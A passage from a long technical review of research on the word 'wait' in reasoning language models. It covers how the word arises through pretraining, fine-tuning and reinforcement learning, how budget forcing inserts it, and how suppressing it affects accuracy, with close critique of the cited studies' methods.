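The same pattern holds across many more models. Kou and colleagues measured 120 finished models and classed a base model as lacking the word "wait" if it wrote it less than once per 20,000 tokens. Eighteen zero-RL runs started from such a base, spread over nine base models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points in these runs, but 17 of the 18 ended with the rate of "wait" still below the threshold.

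The gain in accuracy overstates how much reasoning the models learned. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-32B scores 10.8% with one prompt and 50.4% with another, so reinforcement learning partly teaches a model how to respond to a particular prompt. Even so, the models improved substantially without adopting the word "wait".

Kou and colleagues chose which runs to count partly after seeing some results. Several released models did far worse in their tests than the developers had reported, so the team added a rule excluding any model that reached less than half its published accuracy or ran out of space on at least a fifth of its answers. Without the rule, the result is 22 of 23, so it made little difference.

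The exception is General-Reasoner, a zero-RL model built on Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, roughly a hundred times higher, although one occurrence gives only a rough starting rate. The trained model mostly used the word to open corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same recipe on the larger Qwen3-14B ended at 0.04, just under the threshold. A different recipe on Qwen3-4B reached 0.08 for a while, then fell back to 0.03.

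Counting "wait" in the base model's output would not have picked out this case, because Qwen2.5-32B wrote the word 0 times in 424,454 tokens, which is hardly different from once in 434,190. Kou and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-4B had a latent tendency to write it, because its developer had increased the share of science, code and synthetic data in one stage of pretraining. A word can be rare in a sample of answers and still be fairly likely in the right context. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) offers some support for this idea. It reports that a pretrained model reflected spontaneously in only about 0.6% of its MATH-500 answers, yet its activations already differed between reflective and non-reflective text.

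No other hesitation marker replaced "wait". Kou and colleagues did three of the zero-RL runs themselves, on mathematical versions of Qwen2.5, and looked for sentences that began with openers such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check". Of the openers on their list, these models used almost only "however". A model can recheck its work after "however" as well as after "wait", so these runs show that models can do without the informal word, but not how much they rechecked.

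### Fine-tuning and mid-training

Trace fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Developers had trained 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that did not use "wait", and 13 of the 14 wrote it at least 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens. The median was 3.54. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" far more often than with "wait", which may reflect the traces it learned from.

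OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, shows when the word can enter a model that nobody has yet trained to answer questions. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published versions from every stage of training:

| Version of OLMo-3 (7 billion parameters) | Accuracy on MATH-500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 35.7% | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 51.2% | 4.94 |

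The obvious candidate for the source of "wait" is the reasoning traces in the mid-training data, which the developer had added to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. But the model also learned to solve problems during mid-training. This could explain the word's appearance too, because the model previously had few solutions to interrupt. Kou and colleagues did not train a version without the traces, so they can link the word to mid-training but not to particular texts.

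The word "wait" did not always mark reflection. A panel of experts judged that it was reflective in 2 of 27 instances from before mid-training and 15 of 27 from after it.

Other recent base models also write "wait". The rate was 4.95 for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and 4.18 for SmolLM3-3B, both of which were pretrained partly on reasoning data. Four base models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family had rates between 0.93 and 1.96. A zero-RL run that starts from a model like these cannot show whether reinforcement learning creates the habit, because the model already has it.

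### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

The Allen Institute also applied zero-RL to the OLMo-3 base and published intermediate versions. The rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and was 12.4 in the final version. Kou and colleagues also applied DeepSeek's ten-word list to these versions, this time correcting for length, and found that the rate rose from 13.7 to 25.8. Reflective words did become more frequent in this run, and "wait" accounts for much of the increase.

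The final version wrote "wait" 36 times in a 2,764-token solution, which includes the line "Wait, 2 is 2/1." On the same problem, the base model wrote the word 10 times in 2,162 tokens, for objections such as "Wait, that can't be right."

The form of the word changed too. At the start, 88.9% of instances had a capital letter and a comma, as in "Wait, is that correct?" By the end only 37.5% did, and the model wrote "Wait no" and "Wait let me" instead. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" rose from 118 to 213 per 1,000 instances. The average length of sentences that began with the word fell from 11.8 words to 6.1.

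This wearing down resembles the change from "going to" to "gonna", but the comparison with human language has limits. Before their main experiments, Kou and colleagues made six predictions based on it. Three failed, one test was inconclusive, and they did not test the other two. For example, they expected "wait" to settle into a fixed position, but about nine in ten instances opened a sentence both before and after reinforcement learning. They also expected "wait" to lose its connection with errors, but it did not.

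The increase varied with the problems. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, the rate rose from 4.6 to 17.1. On the much harder 2024 AIME, it rose from 5.0 to 7.4. If training had taught the model to hesitate on difficult problems, the AIME rate should have risen more than the GSM8K rate. However, these figures cover only finished answers, so they omit the model's longest attempts at hard problems.

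Prompts and sampling settings mattered even more. The final version wrote "wait" only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens on science and engineering questions when the prompt contained five worked examples. On MATH-500, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 raised its rate to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its answers reached the length limit. A marker rate therefore applies only to the conditions under which it was measured, and comparisons between studies that used different settings are unreliable.

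Reinforcement learning does not always make "wait" much more common. Zero-RL on MiMo-7B raised the rate from 4.95 to 6.62, a much smaller increase than in OLMo-3. After the Allen Institute fine-tuned OLMo-3, reinforcement learning raised the rate only from 3.9 to 4.5, and the comma became more common again.

Kou and colleagues also trained the OLMo-3 base for 400 steps with their own recipe. The rate of "wait" ended at 0.81 times its starting value, while in the Allen Institute's run it had reached 1.58 times by the same step. Their recipe had no KL penalty, an optional term that discourages a model from moving far from where it started. With a small penalty added, the rate ended at 0.97 times its starting value, so the missing penalty does not explain why the two recipes differ so much. It is still unknown which part of the Allen Institute's recipe makes the word more frequent.

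### Planting the word

Comparisons between finished models cannot separate the effect of the word from the effects of everything else in their training data. Kou and colleagues therefore added "wait" to a model that lacked it, by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematical version of Qwen2.5 on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,". They then applied zero-RL as in their other runs, and predicted that the word would become more common.

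After fine-tuning, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it did not write the word once in about 3 million tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average answer shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

The answers also became shorter, so training could have removed "wait" simply by favouring short answers. After fine-tuning, 48.4% of the model's answers hit the 3,072-token limit and earned no reward. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the rate of "wait" in finished answers still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. By a rule they had set in advance, this meant that training worked against the word itself.

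The control makes length a much weaker explanation but does not rule it out, because 23.3% of answers still hit the higher limit at the start. The fine-tuned model also got stuck in loops in 15% to 20% of its answers, depending on the settings. If "wait" often led into a loop, reinforcement learning would reduce its use under any limit.

A second version of the experiment used "Next," in place of "Wait,". Reinforcement learning removed about 88% of the planted uses of "Next,", although the word expresses no hesitation. In the run with "Wait,", "Next," became almost five times as common. The training may partly have undone a superficial change in style and returned the model to its earlier way of writing.

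The planted word also had no function. It was placed at the start of sentences in solutions that were already correct, whereas in R1's traces it often introduces a second look at an earlier step. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can remove "wait" while accuracy improves, but not what would happen if a model had learned the word together with useful rechecking.

### R1-Zero again

None of these experiments repeats DeepSeek's run. Kou and colleagues studied reinforcement learning runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as R1-Zero has. They looked only at mathematics in English and at rewards for the final answer. Most of the training histories are single runs, so repeating the same recipe might have produced a different rate of "wait". Larger models may also behave differently. Ring-Zero's developers report that self-verification emerged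 while they trained the trillion-parameter zero-RL model, but Kou and colleagues point out that the developers do not give the base model's rate of "wait".

Even so, the evidence suggests that R1-Zero inherited "wait" from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which could already write the word and had reasoning traces in its training data. Reinforcement learning probably made a rare word more common, as it did in General-Reasoner. Measuring the rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in DeepSeek-V3-Base and in R1-Zero at successive stages of training would test this directly.

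Inheritance also explains the use of "wait" better in later models than in the first ones. The models that learned "wait" from R1 learned it from traces derived from R1-Zero's, and the traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data presumably came from earlier reasoning models too. The first reasoning models had far fewer such traces to learn from, and it is still unclear how much of their use of "wait" came from ordinary human writing.

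## What happens when "Wait" is inserted: budget forcing

To test whether "wait" affects the answer, we can add the word to a trace and see whether the answer changes. This is a better test than comparing traces that contain "wait" with traces that don't, because a model may write the word mainly when its reasoning is already going wrong.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made this test popular in *s1*. They also ran into the problem with comparing natural traces. When they sampled traces from their model until one fit under a length limit, tighter limits gave higher accuracy. They suspect that the model was on the right track from the start in short traces, but made mistakes and backtracked in long ones. The result doesn't show whether making a particular trace longer would help or hurt.

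### How s1 works

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest way to build a model that does better when it thinks for longer, as OpenAI had reported for o1. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them in mathematics, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety of subject. Only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers were correct, which they accepted because they wanted to teach the model how to reason rather than teach it the answers. They used this set to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an assistant made from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 processors and produced a model they called s1-32B.

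When a reasoning model has finished its trace, it writes a special marker and moves on to the answer. Budget forcing controls the length of the trace through this marker, in either direction:

- If the trace reaches a set limit, the software writes the marker itself, sometimes followed by "Final Answer:". The model then has to answer with what it has.
- If the model tries to write the marker too early, the software blocks it and adds "Wait" to the trace. The model continues from there as if it had written the word itself. The software can repeat this each time the model tries to stop.

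In one example, s1-32B counts the letter r in "raspberry". It goes through the word letter by letter but skips the last r, giving y as the eighth letter, and concludes that there are 2. It would stop there, but the software adds "Wait". The model continues with "let's re-read the question carefully", spells the word again and counts 3, which is correct.

The model's answer then attributes the error in the first count to "a quick reading of the word", but that count was slow and went wrong because the model skipped a letter. In the printed excerpt, the model counts again and gets a different number without checking the first count for the mistake.

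### From 15 problems to 17

Budget forcing raised s1-32B's score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. With only two insertions of "Wait", the model solved 16.

Muennighoff and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token. The trace before the first insertion is therefore the same with and without forcing, so any change in the answer is due to forcing, not random sampling. But a gain of two correct answers is weak evidence that forcing would help on other problems. Suppose only two answers changed, both from wrong to right. If an insertion were as likely to spoil an answer as to fix one, two changes would both be improvements one time in four.

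The score of 56.7% is also the best of five settings, chosen on the same 30 problems, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Muennighoff and colleagues also show a graph in which accuracy climbs steadily with the length of the trace, but this may be weaker evidence than it looks. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of this kind of climb to the other half of the method, which cuts traces short. A graph that starts with traces the software stopped far too early will rise steeply even if "Wait" does nothing.

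The limit also explains part of the gains on other tests. Budget forcing raised the score on MATH-500 from 92.6% to 93.0%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 56.6% to 59.6%. But with a limit of about 30,000 tokens and no "Wait", the model scored 93.0% and 57.6%, because the limit made it give a best guess when it was stuck in a loop. Inserting "Wait" therefore added nothing on MATH-500 and four correct answers on GPQA Diamond.

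### Is a longer trace enough?

If "Wait" does help, one reason may be the extra computation, since the model runs again for every token it writes. Another may be that the model gets a second attempt at the answer. The word itself may also matter, because it makes the model look for a mistake.

Making the model continue without giving it a word tests whether extra computation alone is enough. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end marker twice and added either nothing or one of three words. The table shows the number of correct answers in each case.

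| Added after blocking the marker | AIME 2024 (of 30) | MATH-500 (of 500) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker not blocked | 15 | 465 | 114 |
| Nothing | 15 | 451 | 109 |
| "Alternatively" | 15 | 461 | 118 |
| "Hmm" | 15 | 465 | 118 |
| "Wait" | 16 | 465 | 118 |

Forcing the model to continue without adding a word did not improve its score on any of the three tests, and it got 14 fewer answers right on MATH-500. So a longer trace is not enough by itself to improve accuracy. This is the best evidence in the table that the added word has an effect, although on MATH-500 "Wait" and "Hmm" only prevented the drop caused by blocking the marker.

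The comparison is imperfect because the continuations may have differed in length. A model that cannot stop and has no cue for what to do next may also repeat itself. Muennighoff and colleagues report that blocking the marker too often can lead to loops. A stricter test would give the model the same number of extra tokens in every condition, including one with meaningless filler.

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that "Wait" generally works best, but their table hardly supports ranking it above "Hmm". The two differ by one AIME problem and tie on everything else.

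### A second attempt

The raspberry trace looks like a second attempt that happened to go better. This explanation needs one more ingredient, as some simple arithmetic shows. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the insertion. Let f be the share of wrong answers that the insertion fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − p) × f − p × b

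Suppose the model discards its first answer and starts again, with the same chance p of being right on each attempt. Then f = p and b = 1 − p, and the two terms cancel. A second attempt alone therefore doesn't change the average score, although it may raise or lower the score in a single run. The average rises only if the model keeps its right answers more often than its wrong ones.

Appending "Wait" is less likely to raise accuracy when accuracy is already high, because the model has more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. At 80% accuracy, a model that corrects one in five of its wrong answers gains nothing if it also changes one in twenty of its right answers to wrong ones. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* reports that appending "Wait" sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference, because models often switched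 back and forth between answers.

Majority voting also uses several attempts, but the model solves the problem from the start each time, and the most common answer becomes the final answer. If voting does as well as "Wait" for the same number of tokens, there is little reason to extend a single trace instead.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, compared repeated insertions of "Wait" with voting in three of the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. On GSM8K, the smallest normally used 385 tokens per trace. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, repeated insertions of "Wait" lowered its accuracy by about 12 percentage points, while voting raised it by about 10.

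That budget strongly favours voting because it allows about 40 ordinary attempts at an easy question. Accuracy with "Wait" was highest at around 1,100 tokens, enough for only about three attempts. The result shows that forced continuation is a poor use of a large budget, but not that the early gain from "Wait" comes from having a second attempt.

Muennighoff and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about voting. They sampled up to 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the majority answer was still less accurate than s1-32B with budget forcing. But s1-32B is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, so the difference could come from the fine-tuning.

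Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, studied second thoughts that a model had started on its own. They took traces from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output and split them into passages wherever a step began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Then they cut each trace off after different numbers of passages and made the model answer immediately.

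In traces with 6 to 10 passages, accuracy rose as the model continued. In traces with 41 to 45, later passages often added nothing and sometimes lowered accuracy. Stopping these long traces early, drawing several quick answers and taking the most common one worked better. The long traces probably belong to the hardest problems, which would explain their low accuracy, but their early passages already contained enough for a better answer than the model reached by continuing.

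### The choice of word

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, used much more data to compare inserted words. They used the same three small models as Ghosal and colleagues and drew between 6 and 64 answers per question. They allowed each trace up to three forced continuations and 9,216 tokens. Besides the words from s1, they tested the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again" and a new token they created.

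A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Ringel and colleagues added one token, which is not a word in any language, to each model's vocabulary and started it with the embedding of "Wait". They then trained only this embedding, using reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics questions. Training rewarded the model for giving a correct answer in the requested format after the token.

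The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a revised version of GSM8K. The standard errors, which measure the random variation between repeated answers, are below 0.7 percentage points.

| Inserted text | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 88.8 | 78.4 |
| "Critique your previous step and try again" | 76.1 | 88.9 | 77.8 |
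| "Alternatively" | 78.8 | 89.3 | 79.8 |
| "Hmm" | 79.5 | 91.2 | 85.2 |
| "Wait" | 80.1 | 91.7 | 84.9 |
| Learned token | 83.7 | 94.9 | 93.8 |

"Wait" and "Hmm" both helped all three models, and the two words worked about equally well. "Alternatively" helped much less. On the 2024 AIME, where Ringel and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem, "Wait" added 0.1, 1.1 and 2.7 percentage points for the three models. Only the 2.7-point gain is clearly larger than the random variation, and all three gains are well below the 6.7 points that s1 gained in a single run.

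The instruction to critique the previous step did not help at all, although it is the clearest request for a check. If these models responded to words as a person would, it should have worked at least as well as "Hmm". They more likely learned their responses from R1's traces, where "Wait" and "Hmm" often come before a second look and self-addressed instructions are probably rare. A word's effect would then depend on the kind of text that usually followed it in training, which need not match its dictionary meaning.

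The learned token supports the same conclusion, since the models tended to begin checking or reconsidering after it. In a problem about an egg farm, the smallest model first calculates weekly earnings of $7,938. After the learned token, it continues with "no, let me try that again" and arrives at the correct answer, $294. So the model doesn't need the written word "Wait" to reconsider, although the token started out as a copy of "Wait" and may have kept much of its role.

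Part of the learned token's advantage may come from length, because it consistently led to longer traces. Ringel and colleagues argue that the reasoning also improved, since the learned token did better even among answers of similar length. This comparison is weaker evidence than a test with a fixed number of tokens. A trace may be long because the token lengthened it or because the problem was hard, so traces of equal length are not necessarily comparable.

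The format of the answer makes an even bigger difference. The models had to put their final answer in a box. When a program accepted only boxed answers, the smallest model scored 66.0% on GSM8K without an insertion, 62.9% with "Wait" and 80.9% with the learned token. When another language model also judged the answers that the program could not read, the scores rose to 78.1%, 80.1% and 83.7%. Accepting only boxed answers therefore makes "Wait" look harmful instead of helpful and nearly triples the apparent gain from the learned token.

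### When more insertions stop helping

The experiments agree more closely that repeatedly adding "Wait" eventually stops helping. s1-32B stopped improving at about six insertions. In the tests by Ghosal and colleagues, the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K first rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. With further insertions, it fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. On MATH-500, the same model gained 1.5 percentage points at first, then fell to 78.3%, below its normal 83.2%.

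Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is an illusion. They propose a simple model in which every answer is a point on a line. The language model's answers form a bell curve with spread σ, and the reward forms another bell curve around the best answer, with spread σᵣ. If d is the distance between the centres of the two curves, the average reward is

1/√(2π(σ² + σᵣ²)) × exp(−d² / (2(σ² + σᵣ²)))

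For a fixed d, the average reward is largest when σ² + σᵣ² = d². If the answers cluster tightly around a point far from the best one, spreading them out raises the average reward because more of them land near the best answer. With too much spread, too many land far away and the reward falls again. If d is smaller than σᵣ, the answers are already close enough that any extra spread lowers the reward. In this account, "Wait" makes answers more varied without improving the reasoning.

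The answers did become more varied. Ghosal and colleagues drew several answers after each insertion and measured their entropy, which is 0 when all answers agree and grows as they differ. On GSM8K, the entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

A near miss on a mathematics problem earns nothing, so the answers are not like points on a line. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a random guess would be right about once in a thousand tries. For accuracy to rise by five percentage points, a modest but real improvement, the right answer must already be among the few the model is likely to give, and the continuation must switch to it more often than away from it. The bell curves are a more convincing picture of the later decline, when the model drifts away from right answers.

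Accuracy starts to decline sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used budget forcing with "Wait" at temperature 0 and found that accuracy on easy problems peaked at about 1,500 tokens, while hard problems benefited up to about 8,000. Beyond 12,000 tokens, more thinking lowered accuracy overall. The effect of budget forcing also varies by model. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), it made little difference to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could lower the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter one.

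Extra thinking after a correct answer may do no harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which only wastes tokens, from harmful overthinking, which makes the result worse. R1's robe trace is an example of the verbose kind, and its round-table trace shows how the harmful kind can start. An inserted "Wait" can lead to either, because the software adds it without checking whether the answer so far is right.

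Training can help a model handle forced continuation better. Qu and colleagues trained models with an extra reward for progress, which they measured by making the model answer at different points in its trace. A passage that raises the model's accuracy from 40% to 55% has made 15 percentage points of progress. They then forced models to continue up to eight times, rotating between "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" to prevent loops.

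A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than the alternatives with two, four and six continuations, but its accuracy dipped at eight. The same starting model, trained only on its own correct solutions, lost accuracy throughout. For a smaller model that had already been through reinforcement learning, the type of training made little difference to how forced continuation affected it.

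Longer thinking of any kind helps less on factual questions, because a model can recount the letters in "raspberry" but cannot work out a fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) includes a test on 1,000 such questions. More computation consistently improved the accuracy of only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model and GPT-5-mini also gave more false answers as their traces grew longer.

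### A model that learned to be brief

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested whether inserting "Wait" helps a model that stops too early because of its training. They used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics. Developers usually limit the length of attempts during such training to save computation. In this study, the limit was about 4,000 tokens, and unfinished attempts earned no reward.

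On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 percentage points when both were limited to about 4,000 tokens. When the limit was about 64,000, it scored 30.2 points below the original. At that limit, the original model used 27,300 tokens on average, while the trained one used only about 5,000.

Zavidnyi and colleagues then removed the end marker and final answer from the trained model's response, appended "Wait" and let the model continue, up to four times per problem. This added about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens to the average response. With the large budget, accuracy did not change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 5.0 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

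With the small budget, the same treatment lowered accuracy by 36.1 percentage points on AIME and 51.0 on GPQA Diamond, probably because many responses now reached the limit before giving an answer. With the same budget, when Zavidnyi and colleagues instead stopped the original model at about 4,000 tokens and asked for an answer, its accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points on AIME and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond.

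They conclude that training with a limit compressed the model's reasoning rather than merely teaching it to stop early. The experiment with "Wait" only partly supports this, because even after the insertions, the average AIME response was only about 7,600 tokens, less than a third of what the original model used. Inserting "Wait" made the model continue briefly, but did not restore the long reasoning it had done before training. It is unknown whether the model would still benefit from 20,000 more tokens.

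## What happens when the markers are removed

Removing "Wait" where a model would have written it is a more direct test of whether models need their own hesitation markers than inserting it elsewhere. If the markers help a model find mistakes, accuracy should fall when it cannot write them. Researchers who tried this have reached opposite conclusions.

### Two ways to suppress a word

The simplest way to suppress markers is to instruct the model not to use them. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, told models to reason in "formal, objective language only" and listed the expressions to avoid. A model may not follow such an instruction, and if it does, it may change much more than the listed words.

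The other form is a token ban. Before each token, a model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z(v), and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(v) = exp(z(v)) / (sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u)

The ban sets the score of an unwanted token to minus infinity, or to a very low number, which makes its probability zero or close to it. The probabilities of the other tokens grow in proportion. Suppose the next token has a 60% probability of being "Wait", 30% of being "So" and 10% of being "Therefore". With "Wait" banned, "So" rises to 75% and "Therefore" to 25%. The model then continues with a token that was already possible but less likely than "Wait".

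A ban applies only to the listed words. A model that cannot write "Wait" can still write "Rereading the problem" and do the same check. If the score doesn't change, it could be because checking is useless or because the model kept checking in other words.

### Yu and colleagues' experiment

Yu and colleagues used two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They suppressed 31 words, including "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and averaged the results of five runs. They tested the models on the 2024 AIME, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of varied reasoning puzzles) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects).

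For each condition, the table gives the percentage of problems solved in one try and the percentage solved at least once in 16 tries.

| Test and model size | No suppression | Instruction | Token ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, 1.5 billion | 28.0 / 64.5 | 33.1 / 81.3 | 28.5 / 64.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, 7 billion | 63.7 / 90.9 | 61.6 / 91.1 | 66.0 / 91.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, 1.5 billion | 7.7 / 37.8 | 9.4 / 43.4 | 8.9 / 38.8 |
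| MMLU-Pro, 7 billion | 38.7 / 70.1 | 32.7 / 70.2 | 41.5 / 72.0 |
| AIME 2024, 1.5 billion | 15.1 / 35.3 | 6.7 / 40.0 | 10.1 / 36.3 |
| AIME 2024, 7 billion | 21.6 / 48.1 | 23.3 / 46.7 | 23.4 / 58.8 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 78.6 / 95.9 | 78.2 / 96.0 | 75.6 / 95.1 |
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 91.2 / 97.3 | 87.7 / 98.0 | 89.5 / 98.3 |

With the token ban, the larger model did better in one try on every test except GSM8K. On AIME, it solved about half a problem more out of 30 in one try and about three more in sixteen tries. The smaller model's one-try AIME score fell by a third. Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers are "not uniformly necessary" for solving problems, and that suppressing them mainly changes which solutions a model is likely to try.

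OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each response contained any rechecking. The larger model kept rechecking under the token ban. In one GSM8K solution that uses none of the banned words, a model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem and changes its answer from 170 to 350.

Telling models to avoid "wait" had less predictable effects than the token ban. On GSM8K, the instruction removed rechecking from many of the larger model's responses, while the ban removed it from almost none. On MMLU-Pro, models given the instruction sometimes wrote "wait" more often than before.

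On GSM8K, the larger model lost 3.5 percentage points with the instruction and 1.7 with the ban. We would expect this if rechecking matters more than the words, but the instruction also changed the whole style of the response, which may have caused the larger loss instead.

### The length limit and the count of tries

Yu and colleagues stopped every response at only 4,096 tokens, while the larger reasoning models discussed below averaged more than 12,000 on the same 30 AIME problems. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, so anything that shortens responses will raise the score, even if it doesn't improve the reasoning.

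The results largely fit this explanation. GSM8K questions are easy and rarely need 4,096 tokens, and the token ban lowered both models' one-try scores on them. Most of the gains are on tests where the limit matters more. The smaller model's loss on AIME does not fit, unless the ban also damaged its reasoning. Running the same models with a limit of 32,768 tokens would show whether the explanation is right.

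The smaller model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and random guessing would score about 10%. This is another sign that many responses ended without a usable answer.

Yu and colleagues put much weight on the scores for many tries, where suppression often helped more. But on a multiple-choice test, sixteen tries give a model many chances to pick the right option by luck. Sixteen random guesses among ten options would include the right one with probability

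1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

That is more than either model achieved on MMLU-Pro in sixteen tries, with or without suppression. The rise from 70.1% to 72.0% on MMLU-Pro may mean only that the model's answers became more varied. AIME answers are hard to guess, so the rise from 48.1% to 58.8% on AIME is better evidence that the model found more correct solutions.

The AIME scores for the instruction are less reliable. The smaller model scored 6.7% in one try and 23.3% in two, although a second try can at most double the chance of success. The one-try score probably came from an unlucky set of attempts.

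### Removing ordinary words instead

Banning any set of common words might disturb a model, so Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two control lists. One contained ordinary words such as "large", "first" and "total", and the other contained words about as frequent as the markers in each model's responses. With one try at each question, suppressing the markers gave a higher score than suppressing either control list, for both models, both methods and all four tests.

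Yu and colleagues infer that the markers have a special role in organising reflection. A simpler explanation is that the control words are harder to do without. Depending on the test, these frequency-matched words included "that", "this", "number" and "than", which are hard to avoid in a mathematical argument. The controls show that a model can do without "hmm" more easily than "number", which supports the view that the markers are dispensable.

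The list of markers also went well beyond hesitation words such as "wait" and "hmm". It included "I", "we", "Let", "Using", "Consider" and "Assume". A mathematician may write "Let x be the number of apples" without hesitating. Because Yu and colleagues suppressed all these words together, no change in the scores can be traced to "wait" alone. The list also left out "but" and "however", two of the easiest ways to introduce an objection.

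When the model was instructed to avoid certain words, it made little difference which words were listed. The smaller model scored 28.0% on BIG-Bench Hard without suppression, 33.1% when the instruction listed hesitation markers and 32.4% when it listed random words. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than avoiding the markers, perhaps from being told how to write.

### Shorter traces with a longer limit

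In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a token ban called NoWait to save computation. They listed 17 words from QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "again". They banned every token that contained one of these words, except for unreasonable matches such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". Their token limit was 32,768, eight times that of Yu and colleagues.

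The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, with the reduction in average length in brackets. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than the AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (14%) |

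Five runs of the 30 AIME problems give 150 answers, so a change of two percentage points is only three answers. The traces became much shorter, but accuracy did not clearly change.

Traces without hesitation markers kept nearly all the benefit of the originals. But when Wang and colleagues used a prompt meant to make the models skip their reasoning, Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 81.3% to 25.3%.

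A pair of traces from one AMC problem shows where the savings can come from. Without the ban, Qwen3-32B worked through essentially the same algebra five times, with phrases such as "let me check again" in between. Under the ban, it discarded a false solution as soon as it found one, checked its answer in both original equations and stopped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ban removes only superfluous checks.

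The evidence for this is weaker in tests with images and video. Two models that reason about images lost between 0.1 and 7.3 percentage points of accuracy on each of the four image tests. The largest loss came with the largest reduction in length, when Kimi-VL's traces became 60% shorter.

On a question about the energy of a pendulum, a video model's trace shrank from 2,119 tokens to 445, and the answer stayed the same. Wang and colleagues call the shorter version more logical, but in the passages they print, it describes what a woman does in the video and then gives an answer, with no discussion of energy. The original trace at least covered the effect of adding mass.

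Some models did worse even in mathematics. Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B, three smaller models that Qwen had trained by distillation. Under the ban, their scores fell by more than 5 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and more than 12 on the 2025 AIME. Scores for the larger Qwen3-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, stayed stable.

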